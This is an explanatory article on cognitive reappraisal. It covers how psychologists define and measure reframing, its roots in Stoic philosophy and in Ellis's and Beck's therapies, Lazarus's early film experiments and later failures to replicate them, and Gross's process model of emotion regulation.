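# Cognitive reappraisal: how reframing a situation changes human emotion

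## What is cognitive reappraisal, and how is it measured?

Cognitive reappraisal, or reframing in everyday language, means changing how one interprets a situation in order to influence the emotion it causes. For example, a job candidate who sees an interview as a test to pass or fail may feel anxious in the waiting room. If the candidate comes to see it as a chance to learn about the company, the anxiety may ease. This example comes from *Emotion regulation* (Gross, 2002), a review by the Stanford psychologist James Gross, whose work supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Interest in reappraisal is partly clinical. In *Neural signatures of emotion regulation*, Rieck, Wrobel and colleagues (2024) call it the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on distressing beliefs and habits.

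For experiments, Gross defined reappraisal narrowly, as construing a potentially emotional situation in nonemotional terms. McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, define it more broadly as "changing how one thinks about a situation to influence one's emotional response". The broader definition is more useful because people also reframe to feel more, or to feel something else, as when someone turns anger at a bully into pity. Under this definition, reappraisal must also have the purpose of influencing emotion, so a candidate who calms down on hearing before the interview that the job is already theirs is just learning from news. The purpose need not be conscious, however. Gross and John (2003), in *Individual Differences in Two Emotion Regulation Processes*, hold that people often reappraise automatically, with little deliberation.

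### Emotion and appraisal

Psychologists mostly treat an emotion as a short episode with several parts. The candidate's anxiety includes a feeling (dread), an expression (a tight face), bodily changes (a fast heartbeat, damp palms) and a readiness to act (an urge to leave). The 2025 review *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits* adds a fifth part, appraisal, and describes it as the trigger for the other four.

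An appraisal is a person's evaluation of what a situation means for their goals, their values and their ability to cope. A job candidate's appraisal might be that they need the job, could easily miss out on it and can do little about the interview questions, though few people spell it out like that. Gross contrasts the fear of a snake, which arises almost at once, with anger at a belittling remark about a friend, which takes some thought. Appraisal also explains why one candidate can be frightened and another bored in the same waiting room. Reappraisal revises the evaluation and, if it works, should change the emotional response that follows.

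The parts of an emotion do not always change together. A person's heart can race while their face stays still. Researchers therefore record several parts at once, because they cannot tell from a change in one how the emotion as a whole has changed.

### Distraction, suppression and naming a feeling

Reappraisal is a form of emotion regulation, which is any attempt, deliberate or not, to influence which emotions one has, when one has them, and how one feels or shows them. Gross's process model sorts these attempts into five families by when they act on a developing emotion. Three other things a nervous candidate might do are easy to confuse with reappraisal.

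The candidate could count the ceiling tiles. This is distraction, which shifts attention elsewhere but leaves the meaning of the interview unchanged when attention returns. The candidate could also hide the nerves by keeping a calm face and steady hands. Psychologists call this expressive suppression, and it acts on the outward signs of an emotion already under way. In *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues (2020) found the word "suppression" used for three different instructions: hiding a feeling, stopping the feeling itself, and pushing away thoughts of what caused it. Here it means only hiding the feeling.

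The candidate could also just think "I'm nervous", which names the emotion without changing how they see the interview. But naming a feeling can easily become reappraisal. A candidate who thinks "I'm nervous because I care about this work, and that is no bad thing" has named the nervousness and also reappraised it.

### One trial of the picture task

Most laboratory studies of reappraisal use a version of the same task. A participant looks at a screen, often from inside a brain scanner, and completes a few dozen trials or more. The 2012 study *Sleep quality and neural circuit function supporting emotion regulation* used typical timings. A cue, either "look" or "decrease", appears for two seconds, followed by a photograph for seven seconds. The photograph might show an injured man on a stretcher. After "look", the participant keeps watching and lets any reaction come. After "decrease", the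 participant thinks of something that makes the picture seem less negative, for example that the ambulance came quickly and the man will recover. The participant then has four seconds to give a rating, and the next cue appears after a pause of one to three seconds.

Participants see examples and practise beforehand. The photographs usually come from the International Affective Picture System, a standard collection with published norms for how people respond to each image. In the 2012 study, 21 of the 30 negative pictures showed illness or injury, and the rest showed aggression, hate groups, transport accidents and human waste. Fifteen neutral pictures, mostly of objects, gave a baseline for checking that the negative ones aroused emotion to regulate. Details vary between laboratories. The nine studies pooled in *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations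 of large-scale activation patterns* (Wang, Janet and colleagues, 2026) gave participants between four and eight seconds to regulate their emotions and used between 45 and 240 trials.

For a fair comparison, only the instruction should differ. If the goriest pictures happened to fall on "look" trials, reappraisal would appear to work even if it did nothing. To prevent this, the 2026 study *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Correlates of Cognitive Reappraisal of Negative Emotion* used three sets of ten negative pictures, matched for unpleasantness and intensity. The researchers rotated the sets so that every picture appeared equally often under the instructions to look, to feel less and to feel more.

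The measured effect of reappraisal also depends on the wording of the comparison instruction. Zaehringer and colleagues list several, including "respond naturally" and "maintain" the emotion. People who try to maintain an emotion may keep it stronger than it would otherwise have been, which makes reappraisal look more effective. People who are not told to regulate their emotions may still do some reframing, which reduces the measured difference, so Gross considers this comparison conservative.

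The picture task also covers only part of what people do outside the laboratory. McRae and Gross divide emotion regulation into stages in which a person identifies a need to regulate, selects a strategy, carries it out and monitors the result. In the picture task, the experimenter tells participants when to regulate and which strategy to use, so the task mainly measures how well people can reappraise on command.

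### Calculating the effect

Suppose that participants rate how bad they feel from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). One of them, Ben, sees five unpleasant pictures under each instruction. After "look" he answers 4, 3, 3, 2 and 4, a mean of 3.2. After "decrease" he answers 2, 3, 2, 1 and 3, a mean of 2.2. Ben's reappraisal effect is the difference, 1.0 point. Wang and colleagues scored their participants in this way. Here are Ben and four others, all invented:

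| Participant | Mean after "look" | Mean after "decrease" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Carla | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| David | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Eva | 4.3 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| **Group mean** | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| **Standard deviation** | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The group effect is 0.7 points. That number is hard to compare with a result from another laboratory whose scale runs from 1 to 9, so researchers convert it to an effect size, d, which expresses the difference in standard deviations. A standard deviation is, roughly, the typical distance between one person's score and the group mean. The two conditions here have standard deviations of 0.65 and 0.62, which combine to about 0.63, so

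d = 0.7 / 0.63 ≈ 1.1

By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, d also indicates what share of the "look" scores lie above the average "decrease" score. That share is half when d is 0, about 69 per cent when d is 0.5, and about 86 per cent when d is 1.1. The size of d doesn't show how reliable the estimate is, and with five participants, a d of 1.1 could easily be luck.

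When the same people take part in both conditions, some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the differences (0.39 in the table), which gives a d of 1.8 for the same ratings. This version of d is larger when people who score high under one instruction also tend strongly to score high under the other. Two published values of d are comparable only if both use the same kind of standard deviation.

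### What each measure tracks

A rating is the most direct evidence of how someone feels, but also the easiest to falsify, since the participant can pick any number. Rieck and colleagues name three weaknesses of self-report: people may lack insight into their emotions, may deceive on purpose, and may use the same words to mean different things. In the picture task, participants told to "decrease" their emotion can also tell what the experimenter hopes to see, and some may adjust their ratings to match, which psychologists call a demand effect.

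Researchers measure bodily responses because they regard them as fast, automatic and largely unconscious, according to Zaehringer and colleagues. These measures differ in which dimension of emotion they track. The 2023 review *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults* lists three commonly assumed dimensions: valence, or how unpleasant or pleasant an emotion feels; arousal, or how activated the person is; and motivation to approach or avoid something. Research on bodily responses has mostly focused on valence and arousal. The measures also differ in how easily a participant could produce the expected reading without a change in emotion.

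*Corrugator activity* is electrical activity in the muscle that furrows the brow. Electrodes on the skin detect it even when no frown is visible, and it rises with unpleasant feelings. But people can frown or relax the brow at will, so someone who merely hides an emotion can also lower corrugator activity.

The *startle response* is the blink that follows a sudden loud noise. The experimenter plays a burst of noise while the picture is on the screen, and electrodes near the eye record the strength of the blink, which is greater during unpleasant emotion. Because the blink is a reflex that lasts a fraction of a second, participants have very little chance to adjust it.

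*Skin conductance* rises as the sweat glands in the hands become active. It measures arousal rather than valence, so delight and terror can produce the same trace. People cannot lower it just by deciding to, although a deep breath or a hand movement will disturb the recording.

*Heart rate* is harder to interpret. Zaehringer and colleagues group it with the measures that track valence, but warn that bodily movement strongly affects it. Participants can shift it indirectly by tensing their muscles or changing their breathing.

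*Pupil size* increases with arousal, dim light, and mental effort. Since reappraisal takes effort, a wide pupil on a "decrease" trial could reflect hard thinking as easily as strong emotion. People have almost no direct control over their pupils, but they can change the reading by looking at a brighter or darker part of the picture.

The *late positive potential* is a brain wave that scalp electrodes detect, starting about a third of a second after a picture appears. It is larger for emotionally significant pictures, whether pleasant or unpleasant, so it tracks significance more than distress. Participants cannot produce or cancel it directly, but attention affects it, so someone who stares at a dull corner of the picture may shrink the wave without reframing anything.

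*Functional MRI* tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain cell activity by a few seconds. Researchers subtract activity during "look" from activity during "decrease" to find which regions differ, often focusing on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that responds to threatening and otherwise significant events. Participants cannot set the signal at will, but any change in what they think about can alter it, so the difference reflects the mental work of reappraising as well as any change in emotion. Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, add that blood vessels and the scanner itself affect these readings in ways unrelated to regulation.

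### Differences within a person and between people

The 0.7-point difference in the table is a within-person effect, because the same five people gave ratings under different instructions. Much other research on reappraisal compares one person with another, usually with the Emotion Regulation Questionnaire, which Gross and John published in 2003. Respondents rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six are about reappraisal, such as controlling one's emotions by "changing the way I think about the situation I'm in", and four are about suppression, such as "I control my emotions by not expressing them". The scores measure what people believe they habitually do, but not how well either strategy works when they try it.

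The two kinds of results can point in opposite directions. For example, Ruth and Omar might each rate their mood out of 10 every evening for ten days and note whether they reframed anything.

| | Days with reframing | Mood on those days | Mood on other days | Average mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Omar | 2 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Ruth reframes more than the other person and is happier on average. Yet each person's mood is 1.5 points worse when they reframe. Both patterns can hold because people tend to reframe when something has gone wrong. Sicorello and colleagues use a similar case to warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that an association between people must also hold within each person, or the reverse.

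Neither comparison in the diary shows what effect reframing had. Bad days may have prompted it, and Ruth may be happier for unrelated reasons. In the picture task, the experimenter decides when people reappraise, so a difference in ratings between instructions cannot arise because people chose to reappraise at bad moments. However, this control doesn't explain why David's ratings fell by 1.2 points and Ana's by 0.3. David may be better at reappraising, or he may just have had more distress to reduce.

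## How did the idea develop from the Stoics to cognitive therapy and the first experiments?

The idea that people can change a feeling by reinterpreting a situation is much older than psychology. The Stoics, a school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, built a detailed theory of emotion on it. The *Handbook of Epictetus*, a short manual that a student compiled from the Stoic philosopher's teaching in the second century AD, begins by separating what is up to us, such as our opinions, from what is not, such as our bodies, possessions and reputations. The fifth chapter applies this distinction to distress. Stein (1975), in *A Comparison of Three Cognitive Strategies in the Experimental Reduction of Stress*, quotes the chapter's best-known line in an old translation: "Men are disturbed not by things, but by the views they take of them."

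Epictetus argues that if death itself were dreadful, Socrates would have found it so, but Socrates faced it calmly. This example shows that the event alone doesn't determine the emotion. The Stoics also needed the claim that death is not an evil, which the example doesn't establish because Socrates could have been wrong about it.

### Impression, assent and emotion

Suppose a merchant hears that a ship carrying most of his money has sunk. An impression forms in his mind that the ship is gone and that this is terrible. He can assent to the impression, accepting it as true, or withhold his assent. The Stoics thought he would grieve only if he assented. Zeno seems to have treated grief as a shrinking of the mind that follows the judgement, while Chrysippus, who led the school later in the third century BC, identified grief with the judgement itself. The philosopher Katja Vogt translates the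 Stoics' term as "emotions" rather than "affections" because "affection" suggests something that befalls a passive person, not something that depends on active assent.

Chrysippus held that grief involves two judgements. The merchant judges that something bad is present and that it is fitting to be moved by it. If he dropped the second judgement, he could still think the loss bad but stay calm.

The Roman statesman Cicero, who took up the subject in 45 BC after his daughter's death, collected everyday evidence for this idea. His *Tusculan Disputations* describes mourners who catch themselves being cheerful, reproach themselves and return to their sadness, and adults who punish children for playing in a house of mourning. Cicero also tells how the companions of the Roman general Pompey saw him murdered off the coast of Egypt. They thought only of urging on the rowers, and began to weep when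 they reached safety at Tyre. Cicero took this as proof that people can put grief off. But the escape may have taken up all their attention, in which case distraction delayed their grief, rather than a judgement about when to grieve.

A consoler could challenge either judgement. Cleanthes, who led the school before Chrysippus, would have told the merchant that his loss was no evil at all. Chrysippus preferred to attack the belief that grieving is a duty. Cicero thought Chrysippus's method the soundest in theory but hard to use on someone in the middle of grief. He objected to Cleanthes's method by citing Alcibiades, a gifted young Athenian who, as the story goes, wept when Socrates convinced him that he was no better than a common porter. The Stoics themselves considered a lack of virtue a real evil, so a Stoic could not honestly console Alcibiades by saying that nothing bad had happened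 to him.

People also react before they have time to judge anything. Soldiers turn pale as they arm for battle, and a speaker's hands stiffen before a speech. In *To Novatus on Anger*, an essay from the first century AD, Seneca accepts that "the first prompting is involuntary" but denies that it is anger. He defines anger as the impulse that "has not only admitted the impression of injury but also approved it".

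Seneca's account of anger has three stages. First, an apparent injury jolts the mind, whatever the person thinks about it. The person then forms the view that revenge would be right, and at this point reason can still overturn it. In the last stage, the person wants revenge whether or not it is right, and reason has lost control. The opening jolts, which scholars call "first movements", include bodily changes such as pallor, tears, deep sighs and a sudden flash of the eyes. Seneca insisted that none of these is a sign of emotion and that a wise person has them too.

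### Posidonius's objection

Posidonius, a Stoic of the early first century BC, attacked Chrysippus's theory. His books are lost, but the physician Galen reported his arguments more than two centuries later. A year after the shipwreck, the merchant may still believe that the loss was terrible but no longer weep over it. If his grief were that judgement, it should last as long as he holds it. Posidonius also pointed out that animals and small children show fear and anger, although the Stoics thought them incapable of assent, and that music without words can rouse or calm people. He concluded that emotions come from a part of the soul distinct from reason, and that this part eventually becomes sated with grief.

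The Stoics had several replies. Zeno had defined grief as a *fresh* opinion that something bad is present, and Cicero explains that an opinion is fresh as long as it keeps its force, however old it is. His example is Queen Artemisia, who built the tomb at Halicarnassus for her husband Mausolus and grieved until she died, because her opinion was fresh every day. Chrysippus had noticed that grief fades, and suggested that a person can go on believing that something bad is present while the impulse to shrink from it weakens. His two judgements allow for this, because the merchant may still think his loss is bad after he stops thinking that it calls for grief. A Stoic could also say that the cases of animals and music involve first movements, not emotions.

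These replies make the theory consistent with the facts but harder to test. Calling the opinion "fresh" describes how grief fades without explaining it. If the merchant stopped believing that grief is fitting, that would explain the fading, but only if we could tell whether he still believed this without checking whether he still grieved. The dispute matters to anyone who hopes to argue themselves out of a feeling, because if Posidonius was right, they could change their mind completely and still be upset.

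### Ellis and Beck

The Stoics meant their theory to be used. According to the introduction to a modern translation of Seneca's *On Anger*, Chrysippus, Cicero and Seneca all explained what the passions are and then gave advice on curing them. In the 1950s and 1960s, two Americans trained in psychoanalysis turned the same combination of explanation and advice into a form of psychotherapy.

Albert Ellis, a psychologist in New York, gave up psychoanalysis in the mid-1950s and began to argue with his patients about their beliefs. His method later became known as rational emotive behaviour therapy. In *Reason and Emotion in Psychotherapy* (1962), Ellis wrote that he had drawn its central principle from his sessions with patients, but that the Stoics had discovered it first. He described the principle as a sequence of an activating event (A), a belief about it (B), and an emotional and behavioural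 consequence (C). Patients usually think that the event causes the consequence, and Ellis taught them to look for the belief.

Take the job candidate from the waiting room, and suppose that the company turns the candidate down.

| | Before therapy | After disputing the belief |
|---|---|---|
| **A: event** | The company rejects the candidate | The same |
| **B: belief** | "I had to get that job. Failing to get it proves I'm worthless." | "I wanted that job, and I'm sorry I didn't get it. It doesn't make me worthless." |
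| **C: consequence** | Despair; the candidate stops applying | Disappointment; the candidate applies elsewhere |

The therapist disputes the belief to move the candidate from the left-hand column to the right. The therapist asks why the candidate *had* to get this job, as opposed to wanting it very much, and how one rejection could settle the worth of a whole person. Ellis thought that such demands, the "musts", caused most of the harm. He didn't try to remove all unpleasant feeling, so the candidate in the right-hand column is still disappointed.

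Aaron Beck, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania, came to a similar view through research on depression in the early 1960s. He noticed that his depressed patients had quick, unprompted thoughts, which he called automatic thoughts, and that in them the patients judged themselves, the world and the future negatively. He also catalogued the errors in these thoughts, such as overgeneralisation, or drawing a sweeping rule from a single event. With A. John Rush, Brian Shaw and Gary Emery, he wrote *Cognitive Therapy of Depression* (1979), which traces the therapy's "philosophical origins" to the Stoics.

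Beck's main technique is now known as cognitive restructuring, in which the patient identifies a distressing belief, tests it against the evidence and revises it. If the rejected candidate thinks "nobody will ever hire me", Beck would have the candidate treat this as a hypothesis and ask whether anyone has made an offer before, or whether the company gave a reason. The candidate might call and learn that the job went to someone who already worked there. Ellis's questions are mostly about what it would mean if the belief were true. He would often skip Beck's inquiries and ask the candidate to imagine never being hired, and to consider whether that would make them worthless. Neither model settles whether the change in belief is what relieves the patient.

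Ellis and Beck both took from the Stoics the claim that events affect emotions through beliefs, and the practice of examining those beliefs by argument. They left out the Stoics' theory of value, which holds that only virtue is good and only vice is bad. Jobs, money, health and even life are "indifferent", although it is reasonable to prefer having them. A Stoic would therefore also correct the belief in the right-hand column of the table if the candidate meant that losing the job was truly bad. The Stoics also thought it was a mistake to be overjoyed at getting the job, but Ellis and Beck did not set out to rid people of joy.

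The aims also differ. The Stoics wanted true judgements about what matters and expected calm to follow from them, whereas Ellis and Beck corrected beliefs to relieve distress. The two aims often lead to the same advice, but Alcibiades is an exception. A therapist would probably try to soften his harsh view of himself, while a Stoic would tell him that he was right and should become a better man.

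### Lazarus's film experiments

Neither philosophers nor therapists had shown in a controlled experiment that a change in interpretation changes an emotion. To show that, researchers had to expose people to the same event, vary only how they interpreted it, and measure their emotional response.

By 1960 psychologists called the step between an event and an emotion "appraisal". Kappas (2006), in *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…*, credits Magda Arnold with defining it that year as a cause of emotion. Arnold thought appraisal was immediate and intuitive, and that a related conscious process shapes which emotion a person has. Richard Lazarus, a psychologist at Berkeley, popularised the idea and at first gave more weight to the conscious part, which brought him closer to the Stoics' idea of assent.

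Lazarus came to the subject through research on stress. In *From Psychological Stress to the Emotions* (1993), he recalls that in the 1950s he and his colleagues could not get dependable effects from stressful conditions, which impaired some people's performance, improved other people's and made no difference to the rest. The researchers concluded that they had to take account of each person's motives and thoughts, and for that they needed a standard event that upset nearly everyone.

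Lazarus's group used two films. One was a silent, 17-minute anthropological film of a rite among the Arunta (now usually spelled Arrernte) of central Australia, in which men cut the genitals of adolescent boys with a piece of flint. The other, made to teach woodworkers about safety, showed one man losing part of a finger and another dying when a circular saw drove a board through his body. Kestenbaum (1982), in *A Study of the Defense Mechanism of Intellectualization*, describes how the group tested the film of the rite in 1962 by showing the same students that film and one called *Corn Farming in Iowa*. The students' heart rate, skin conductance and three kinds of self-report all showed more stress during the film of the rite, although the measures correlated poorly with one another.

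In 1964 the group added soundtracks to the silent film. Lazarus took their themes from psychoanalytic ideas about how people defend themselves against threat. A *denial* track told viewers that the people in the film were not hurt or distressed. An *intellectualisation* track treated the rite as an interesting piece of anthropology, remarking that the surgical technique, "while crude", was "very carefully followed". A third track, which Stein calls the "trauma" track, dwelt on the pain and danger. The trauma track raised viewers' stress reactions and the other two lowered them. Viewers inclined to deny threats benefited more from the denial track, and those inclined to intellectualise benefited more from the intellectualisation track.

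Lazarus and Alfert followed this up the same year, using only the denial narrative. Some students heard it as a soundtrack, others heard it before the film began, and a control group heard nothing. According to Gross (1998), in *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, students who heard the soundtrack had slower heart rates, lower skin conductance and more pleasant moods than those who watched in silence. The narrative worked even better when students heard it before the film. Lazarus saw this as a way to "short-circuit" stress by changing the appraisal before the emotion developed. In 1965 his group got a similar result with the woodworking film by telling viewers that the injuries were staged.

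Lazarus and Alfert used personality scales to identify students who habitually denied threats. These students reported less upset than the others did, but their bodies showed more stress. Judged by their ratings alone, they would have seemed the calmest participants.

### Problems with the design

Lazarus (1993) called the effects of the narratives "powerful", but the experiments had weaknesses, the most specific of which concerns timing. Gross points out that in Lazarus and Alfert's study the delay between the baseline recording and the film differed between conditions. Skin conductance and heart rate tend to drift downwards as people settle into a chair. A group that waits longer can start the film at a lower level whatever it has heard, and the researchers may mistake this for an effect of the narrative. The baseline is also doubtful because, as Kestenbaum suggests, people who know an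 upsetting film is coming may already be tense when their "resting" level is recorded.

Another problem is that the control group watched the film without sound, while the soundtrack group heard a calm voice, which may have drawn their attention away from the screen. The trauma track in the earlier experiment makes this less likely, since it was also a voice and made viewers more upset. But Lazarus and Alfert compared denial only with silence.

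The experiments were better evidence that appraisals affect emotion than that people can *re*appraise at will. A student who believes that the boys feel no pain, or that the injuries are fake, has received new information about the film. That student is more like the candidate who hears that the job is already theirs than one who deliberately thinks about the interview in a new way. The information about the rite was false, so a Stoic would not have used it, but it still bears on the Stoics' theory, since a false judgement ought to change an emotion as readily as a true one.

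### Attempts to repeat the result

Koriat, Melkman and colleagues (1972), from Lazarus's own group, noted in *The self-control of emotional reactions to a stressful film* that the experimenter had supplied the interpretation in earlier studies, whereas in life people have to find their own. They showed the woodworking film to 115 male students four times over three days. The first two showings came with no instructions. On the second and third days, 78 of the students watched once while trying to get emotionally involved and once while trying to stay detached, in either order, and the other 37 just watched. Students could detach themselves in any way except by not paying attention.

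Participants reported that they had managed both to detach themselves and to become involved. On a five-point scale comparing their arousal with the first time they saw the film, both groups averaged 1.6 after detachment, compared with 2.7 and 2.3 after involvement. The heart rate results differed from these ratings. The table gives the average rise in beats per minute during the three accidents.

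| | Just watching | Detachment | Involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Third showing** | 14.2 | 14.8 | 17.3 |
| **Fourth showing** | 11.9 | 12.5 | 16.2 |

Involvement raised the heart rate, but detachment didn't lower it below the level of students who just watched. If anything it was slightly higher, and skin conductance showed the same pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant. Koriat and colleagues suggested that the students may have failed to detach themselves, or that the effort of doing so may have aroused the body and cancelled out any benefit. We can't tell which from the ratings, because the students who just watched did not answer a comparable question. Seneca might have said that the students withheld their assent and their bodies reacted anyway, but an experimenter could equally say that they reported detachment because the instructions asked for it.

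Later summaries were sometimes less careful. Three years later, Stein wrote that both the bodily measures and the self-reports showed students reducing their arousal, which is true only if one compares detachment with involvement.

Kestenbaum asked 48 male students either to think about a stressful film and try to understand it, or just to watch it. Heart rate and self-reports showed no clear result. Skin conductance was lower in the students who tried to understand the film. But the difference became significant only after Kestenbaum excluded students with extreme or negative readings, so it is weak evidence of an effect.

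The best-known failure came a few years later, in *Are stress responses influenced by cognitive appraisal?* (Steptoe and Vögele, 1986). The researchers divided volunteers into three groups and showed them a distressing film. One group was told to watch it in a detached, analytic way, another was told to focus on their physical sensations and experience them fully, and a control group got no specific instructions. The researchers recorded heart rate, skin conductance and breathing throughout, and asked for distress ratings at intervals. The analytic group did not differ significantly from the control group on the ratings or the bodily measures. Focusing on sensations, which involves no reinterpretation of the film, reduced heart and skin responses but did not change the ratings. Steptoe and Vögele suggested that responses depended on whether people directed their attention to the film or to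 their own bodies.

Unlike Lazarus and Alfert, Steptoe and Vögele told people how to watch and did not tell them that nobody was hurt. Their result leaves open whether a convincing denial reduces stress. It counts more directly against the idea that people can calm themselves by adopting a detached view, which is what "reappraisal" came to mean in the laboratory. A non-significant difference can't rule out a small benefit, but together with the heart rates of Koriat's students, it gave little reason to expect a large effect on the body.

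By the late 1990s, therapists and emotion theorists had long accepted that people can reduce negative emotion by thinking differently. When Gross looked for experimental support in 1998, he found one failure to replicate Lazarus's work, by Steptoe and Vögele, and only one success, from 1990. He called the empirical foundation "surprisingly weak". His own experiment that year, based on his process model, compared reappraisal directly with suppression.

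## At what point in an emotion does reframing act?

Gross designed the process model to resolve a conflict in research on health. Therapists from Freud to Beck held that people stay mentally well by regulating their emotions. Doctors in psychosomatic medicine, which links mental states to bodily illness, thought that controlling emotions could make people ill. They connected held-back anger with high blood pressure and held-back crying with asthma. In 1998, Gross suggested that the two groups were studying different kinds of control. Therapists mostly worked on the thoughts that precede an emotion, while the doctors worried about people who were already emotional and held it in. If he was right, the effect of controlling an emotion might depend on when a person intervenes.

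### Four steps and five ways to intervene

The model starts from a sequence that many emotion researchers agreed on. Gross and Barrett (2011), in *Emotion Generation and Emotion Regulation*, set it out in four steps: situation, attention, appraisal and response. Suppose Nina, a student, spends the night before an exam at a study session with other nervous students (situation). She notices how much they seem to know (attention) and concludes that she will fail and that failing will prove she is stupid (appraisal). She then feels dread, her heart speeds up and her face tightens (response). The situation can also be in her head, since remembering the session later, as she lies in bed, could start the same sequence.

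*Emotion Regulation and Cognition* (2014) calls this account the "modal model" and lists malleability as one of its core features. An appraisal makes some responses likely but not certain, so Nina can want to run out of the room and still stay in her chair.

People can intervene at each step, and in two ways at the situation step. This gives five families of strategies, which Gross illustrated using an exam.

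*Situation selection* means choosing which situations to be in. Nina could skip the study session and have dinner with a friend who always makes her laugh. She has to guess how each evening would make her feel, and relief now may cause problems later. Gross gives the example of a shy person who feels calmer by avoiding company but ends up isolated.

*Situation modification* means changing a situation one is already in. If the friend asks whether Nina is ready for the exam, Nina can say she would rather talk about something else.

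*Attentional deployment* means choosing what to focus on. If the friend keeps talking about the exam, Nina can distract herself by reading the menu. This family also includes rumination, or going over a worry repeatedly, which can make an emotion worse.

*Cognitive change*, which includes reappraisal, is giving the situation a different meaning. Nina keeps thinking about the exam, but tells herself that it's only a test and not a measure of her worth. She could also change her view of her ability to cope, for example by recalling that she has passed harder exams.

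*Response modulation* means changing the emotional response itself. Nina could keep her worry from showing, which is suppression, or take a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Gross gives the example of a student who hides their embarrassment after failing an exam.

Gross calls the first four families "antecedent-focused" because people use them before the response has fully developed. He calls response modulation "response-focused". Reappraisal comes earlier than suppression but later than the other antecedent-focused strategies.

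### What the model predicts

In the model, the appraisal sets off the whole emotional response. If Nina comes to see the exam as less of a threat before that response develops, her feelings, facial expressions and physical reactions should all be weaker. She doesn't have to control each of them separately, and once the new interpretation has taken hold, she has little left to control.

If she only hides her anxiety, the exam still looks like a threat. The urge to frown or fidget keeps returning, and she has to keep blocking it. Her face may look calm, but the dread should remain. Gross expected the effort of blocking these urges to raise activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action. He also expected heart rate to fall, because people who hide an emotion move less. The table shows his predictions for an unpleasant emotion, compared with not trying to regulate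 it.

| | Reappraisal | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| **Feeling** | Weaker | About the same |
| **Expression** | Weaker | Weaker |
| **Sympathetic activity** | Lower | Higher |
| **Heart rate** | Lower | Lower |
| **Effort** | Little once the new interpretation is in place | Continuous |

Feeling and sympathetic activity are the rows that best separate the two strategies, and Gross's 1998 experiment measured both.

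Besides the order of the steps, the prediction assumes that the parts of an emotion rise and fall together. They don't always, so a milder appraisal could ease Nina's dread but leave her heart racing. The prediction also assumes that hiding an expression doesn't weaken the feeling behind it. The facial feedback hypothesis, which holds that expressions influence feelings, implies the opposite. Gross knew this, but relied on earlier findings that suppression has little effect on how unpleasant emotions feel.

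Timing alone doesn't explain the difference in effort either. A beta blocker acts late, on the response, but Nina doesn't have to concentrate to keep it working. Skipping the study session acts early and might lower her marks. Suppression should be tiring because a person has to keep blocking an impulse, but not every late strategy requires that. The review *Emotion Regulation in Adulthood: Timing Is Everything* states the prediction for early and late strategies in general, but its reasoning fits reappraisal and suppression much better than it fits the five families as a whole.

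### The extended model

Nina's anxiety will pass through the four steps more than once. Gross acknowledged in 1998 that his model left out the "dynamic and recursive nature of emotion", and in 2015 he published an extended version built from repeated cycles.

In each cycle a person perceives something, values it as good or bad, and acts. The commentary *Foundations and Extensions for the Extended Model* compares the cycle to a control loop, in which a gap between the current state and a desired state produces a response. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room is too cold. Nina perceives that the exam is tomorrow, values this as bad for her, and opens her notes with a pounding heart. Her action changes what she perceives next. If the notes contain a topic she has never studied, she will be more alarmed in the next cycle.

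Another cycle can be about the emotion itself. According to Ochsner (2014), emotions arise when people evaluate a stimulus, and emotion regulation arises when they evaluate the emotion. Nina may notice that she is anxious, judge this to be bad because she needs to sleep, and do something to reduce the anxiety.

In McRae and Gross's model, regulation then goes through four stages. In the identification stage, Nina decides whether her anxiety needs attention. If she doesn't notice it, or thinks it useful because it keeps her studying, she does nothing. In the selection stage, she picks a type of strategy, such as reappraisal. In the implementation stage, she turns the general plan of "thinking about it differently" into a particular thought, such as "it's only a test". In the monitoring stage, which some versions of the model leave out, she checks whether she feels better, then carries on,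 switches strategy or stops.

The stages contain smaller cycles. In the selection stage, a person perceives the available strategies, values each by how well it should work and how hard it would be to carry out, and then acts by choosing one (Petter, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Emotion Regulation, Fast or Slow*).

In experiments on how people choose between distraction and reappraisal, participants tend to choose distraction for the most upsetting pictures and reappraisal for milder ones. Participants usually practise both strategies first, then choose one for each of a series of pictures. The result is one of the most consistent in the field. Petter and colleagues cite a review that counted 51 replications, with an average correlation of 0.61 between intensity and choice (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). The pattern is less clear outside the laboratory, where people have more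 than two options.

A common explanation is that people weigh the benefits of each strategy against its drawbacks. Distraction works quickly even when an emotion is strong, whereas reappraisal takes more mental effort and fails if no convincing alternative interpretation comes to mind. But reappraisal may help more with situations that will happen again, such as arguments with a difficult colleague.

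This explanation does not specify how much future benefit would justify a given amount of effort now. Petter and colleagues wrote equations for the trade-off, and their simulations produced the same pattern of choices seen in real participants. Because the researchers chose their assumptions to explain this pattern, the match shows that the explanation can account for it, but not that people make choices this way.

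### Reappraising when the emotion is already strong

People often start to reframe long after an emotion has begun. Nina may lie awake until two in the morning with her heart pounding before she thinks "it's only a test". By then her response is fully active, yet Gross defines an antecedent-focused strategy as one used before that point.

The same difficulty arises in experiments. Kreibig and Gross (2025), in *Temporal dynamics of negative emotion regulation*, showed participants unpleasant pictures for eight seconds before telling them either to keep viewing or to reappraise. *The Temporal Deployment of Emotion Regulation Strategies During Negative Emotional Episodes* reports that in daily life people use suppression more towards the beginning of an unpleasant episode and reappraisal more towards the end, which is the reverse of the order the model's labels imply.

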